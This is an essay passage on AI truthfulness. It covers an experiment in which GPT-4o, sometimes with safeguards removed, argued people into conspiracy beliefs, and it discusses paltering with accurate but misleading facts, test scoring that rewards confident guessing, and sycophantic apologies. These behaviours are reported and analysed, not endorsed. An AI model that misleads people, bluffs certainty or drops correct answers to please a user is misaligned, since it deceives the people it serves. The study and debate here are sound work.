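*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasion for and against conspiracy theories. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly told the model to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. Another AI system with internet access checked the model's claims and scored their accuracy on the same scale.

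| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for | Fall in belief when it argued against | Accuracy arguing for | Accuracy arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about equally persuasive in either direction, so being convinced was little evidence of whether a theory was true. Its arguments for conspiracy theories contained more falsehoods, but participants rated them as stronger than the arguments against, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. However, arguing against a theory was more likely to produce very large changes. With the safeguards removed, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard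 arguments for it.

When told to be accurate, the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory throughout, it was still much less persuasive than without the instruction. The instruction removed many of the model's false claims, so ignorance can't explain all of them. Costello and colleagues describe the model's capacity for deception as "volitional", but the result shows only that the accuracy of its claims depended on what it was told to do.

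Accurate claims could still mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, arguments for a theory raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. Costello and colleagues think the model was choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. Like the wizard's oath, an instruction to say only true things therefore still allows a speaker to mislead.

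The researchers also tested whether they could reverse the effect. Participants who had heard arguments for a theory were told that the AI might have misled them, and another chatbot corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but few people outside an experiment get a detailed correction straight after someone misleads them.

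### Why models guess

A model may also make false claims because its tests reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that standard training and evaluation encourage models to guess instead of admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by admitting that it doesn't know. Developers who choose the highest-scoring model will tend to choose one that guesses.

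Deducting points for wrong answers discourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average (0.2 − 0.8 × 3). Answering is then worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A test could make the penalty larger when a wrong answer would do more harm, just as the curry cook should be more careful if his friend is allergic to cheese than if the friend merely dislikes it.

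A model that guesses does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, as does a student bluffing through an oral exam. Both mislead people only about how good their reasons for the answer are. Training on ratings can make this worse if raters prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance and don't check either one.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, points out that a model with accurate internal probabilities can still mislead users about how sure it is. Suppose a model gives 50 answers, is 70% sure of each and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states every answer flatly, a user can't tell these answers from ones it is almost certain about. He proposes training models to express doubt in proportion to their uncertainty.

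Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model fails to get right and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026, it reported rates from 4% to 59% for leading models.

Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, so about 72% of the answers it gives are right. If the other guesses on only 4%, it gives about two wrong answers, and about 97% of its answers are right. Real models also differ in how many questions they get right, so a low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model more useful. But the range of guessing rates suggests that developers can reduce guessing a good deal.

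### Indifference without intentions

Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true and hides this from his listeners. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can be indifferent in this sense if it doesn't care about anything.

DeVilling argues that a language model can bullshit. He thinks an assertion is bullshit if the speaker's reward depends on the audience's impression and not on the evidence, which doesn't require any state of mind. He calls a model trained on ratings a "polite liar", although he doesn't think it intends to deceive anyone. In his view, the indifference to truth lies in the training, which rewards a good impression instead of good evidence. In one of his examples, a chatbot gave a user the exact time in Tokyo, then apologised and agreed when the user pointed out that it couldn't know this.

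He overstates the case when he says that truth plays no part in the reward, because raters catch some errors and developers reward correct answers in other ways. Wyatt reports that David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan made a similar objection to the 2024 paper by Hicks and colleagues. Models trained for correctness seem to track the truth at least partly, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Applying the word "bullshit" to everything a model writes would also put an invented list of articles in the same category as a useful report on the flaws in a philosopher's draft.

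Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, rejects the comparison for a different reason. He thinks bullshitters care less about truth than about other motives, such as impressing people, whereas AI has no motives and so "doesn't even rise to the level of indifference". He still thinks people are right to distrust AI, for much the same reason they distrust bullshitters. Even if most of its output is true, it could easily have produced something false. He compares it to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a weak part that could fail on any jump.

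Pritchard bases his view partly on the claim that AI only imitates reasoning and has no contact with the world beyond what people have written. That is hard to accept for current systems, which can search for information, run programs and respond to the results. His parachute analogy also fits decisions where a mistake could be fatal better than it fits choosing a restaurant, for which a source that is right 99% of the time is good enough.

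Both sides cite how readily chatbots admit mistakes. Pritchard takes this as a sign that the system was neither confused about the truth nor trying to deceive. But agreeing with a user is another way to win approval. A better test is to challenge correct answers as well. If the model withdraws them just as readily, its apologies depend on the user's displeasure rather than the evidence.

Wyatt would avoid the question of motives by judging only what a model produces. On this definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't advance any of the inquiry's aims. That makes the invented list of articles bullshit, but not the useful report. The definition lets people criticise a text without deciding whether a machine has a mind, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to believe an answer before checking it. Because it ignores motives, it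 could also cover a careful mechanic's honest mistake but not an indifferent seller's lucky guess.

The counterfactual test can also be run without deciding whether a model has motives. Researchers can change the facts available to the model, keep everything else the same and see whether its claims change. Liang and colleagues did this in their shopping experiment and found that the facts made much less difference after training. Unlike the seller, a model gains nothing from a sale, but training can still select its answers for their effect on people. Whether this is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense depends on whether a system with no motives can hide what it is doing, but a shopper only needs to know whether the answer depends on the facts about the product.

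### Is generated text testimony?

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), argues that even if two people publish identical texts, readers should treat them differently depending on the thinking behind each. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, so others can keep track of when to trust them. Readers can also ask what the writer meant, which alternatives the writer rejected and what remains uncertain. He thinks that language models, as of 2025, have no such thinking behind their words, and concludes that people shouldn't publish generated text as though someone had written it.

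A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, but it may invent a justification as easily as it invented the original claim, so its answers help most when they lead to something the reader can check. Measurements such as Artificial Analysis's guessing rates can also give a model a record of reliability. The model itself still has nothing to lose if it is unreliable, although its developer may lose customers.

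Text can be evidence without being testimony. A thermometer reading, for example, is evidence because it depends on the temperature. Similarly, if a computer has checked a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it. Benson-Tilsen's argument is strongest for claims that readers can't check and have to take on trust, such as reports of personal experiences or expert opinions.

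It is also strongest when nobody has taken responsibility for the text. Someone who checks a generated paragraph and publishes it under their own name vouches for it. Benson-Tilsen replies that anyone who had thoroughly investigated the subject could write something better. That may often be true, but it is an objection to the paragraph's quality, and whoever published it is still responsible for what it says.

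A car dealer can take responsibility in the same way for a chatbot on his website. If he refunds buyers when it wrongly tells them that a gearbox is new, he has a reason to make sure its answers come from the service book.
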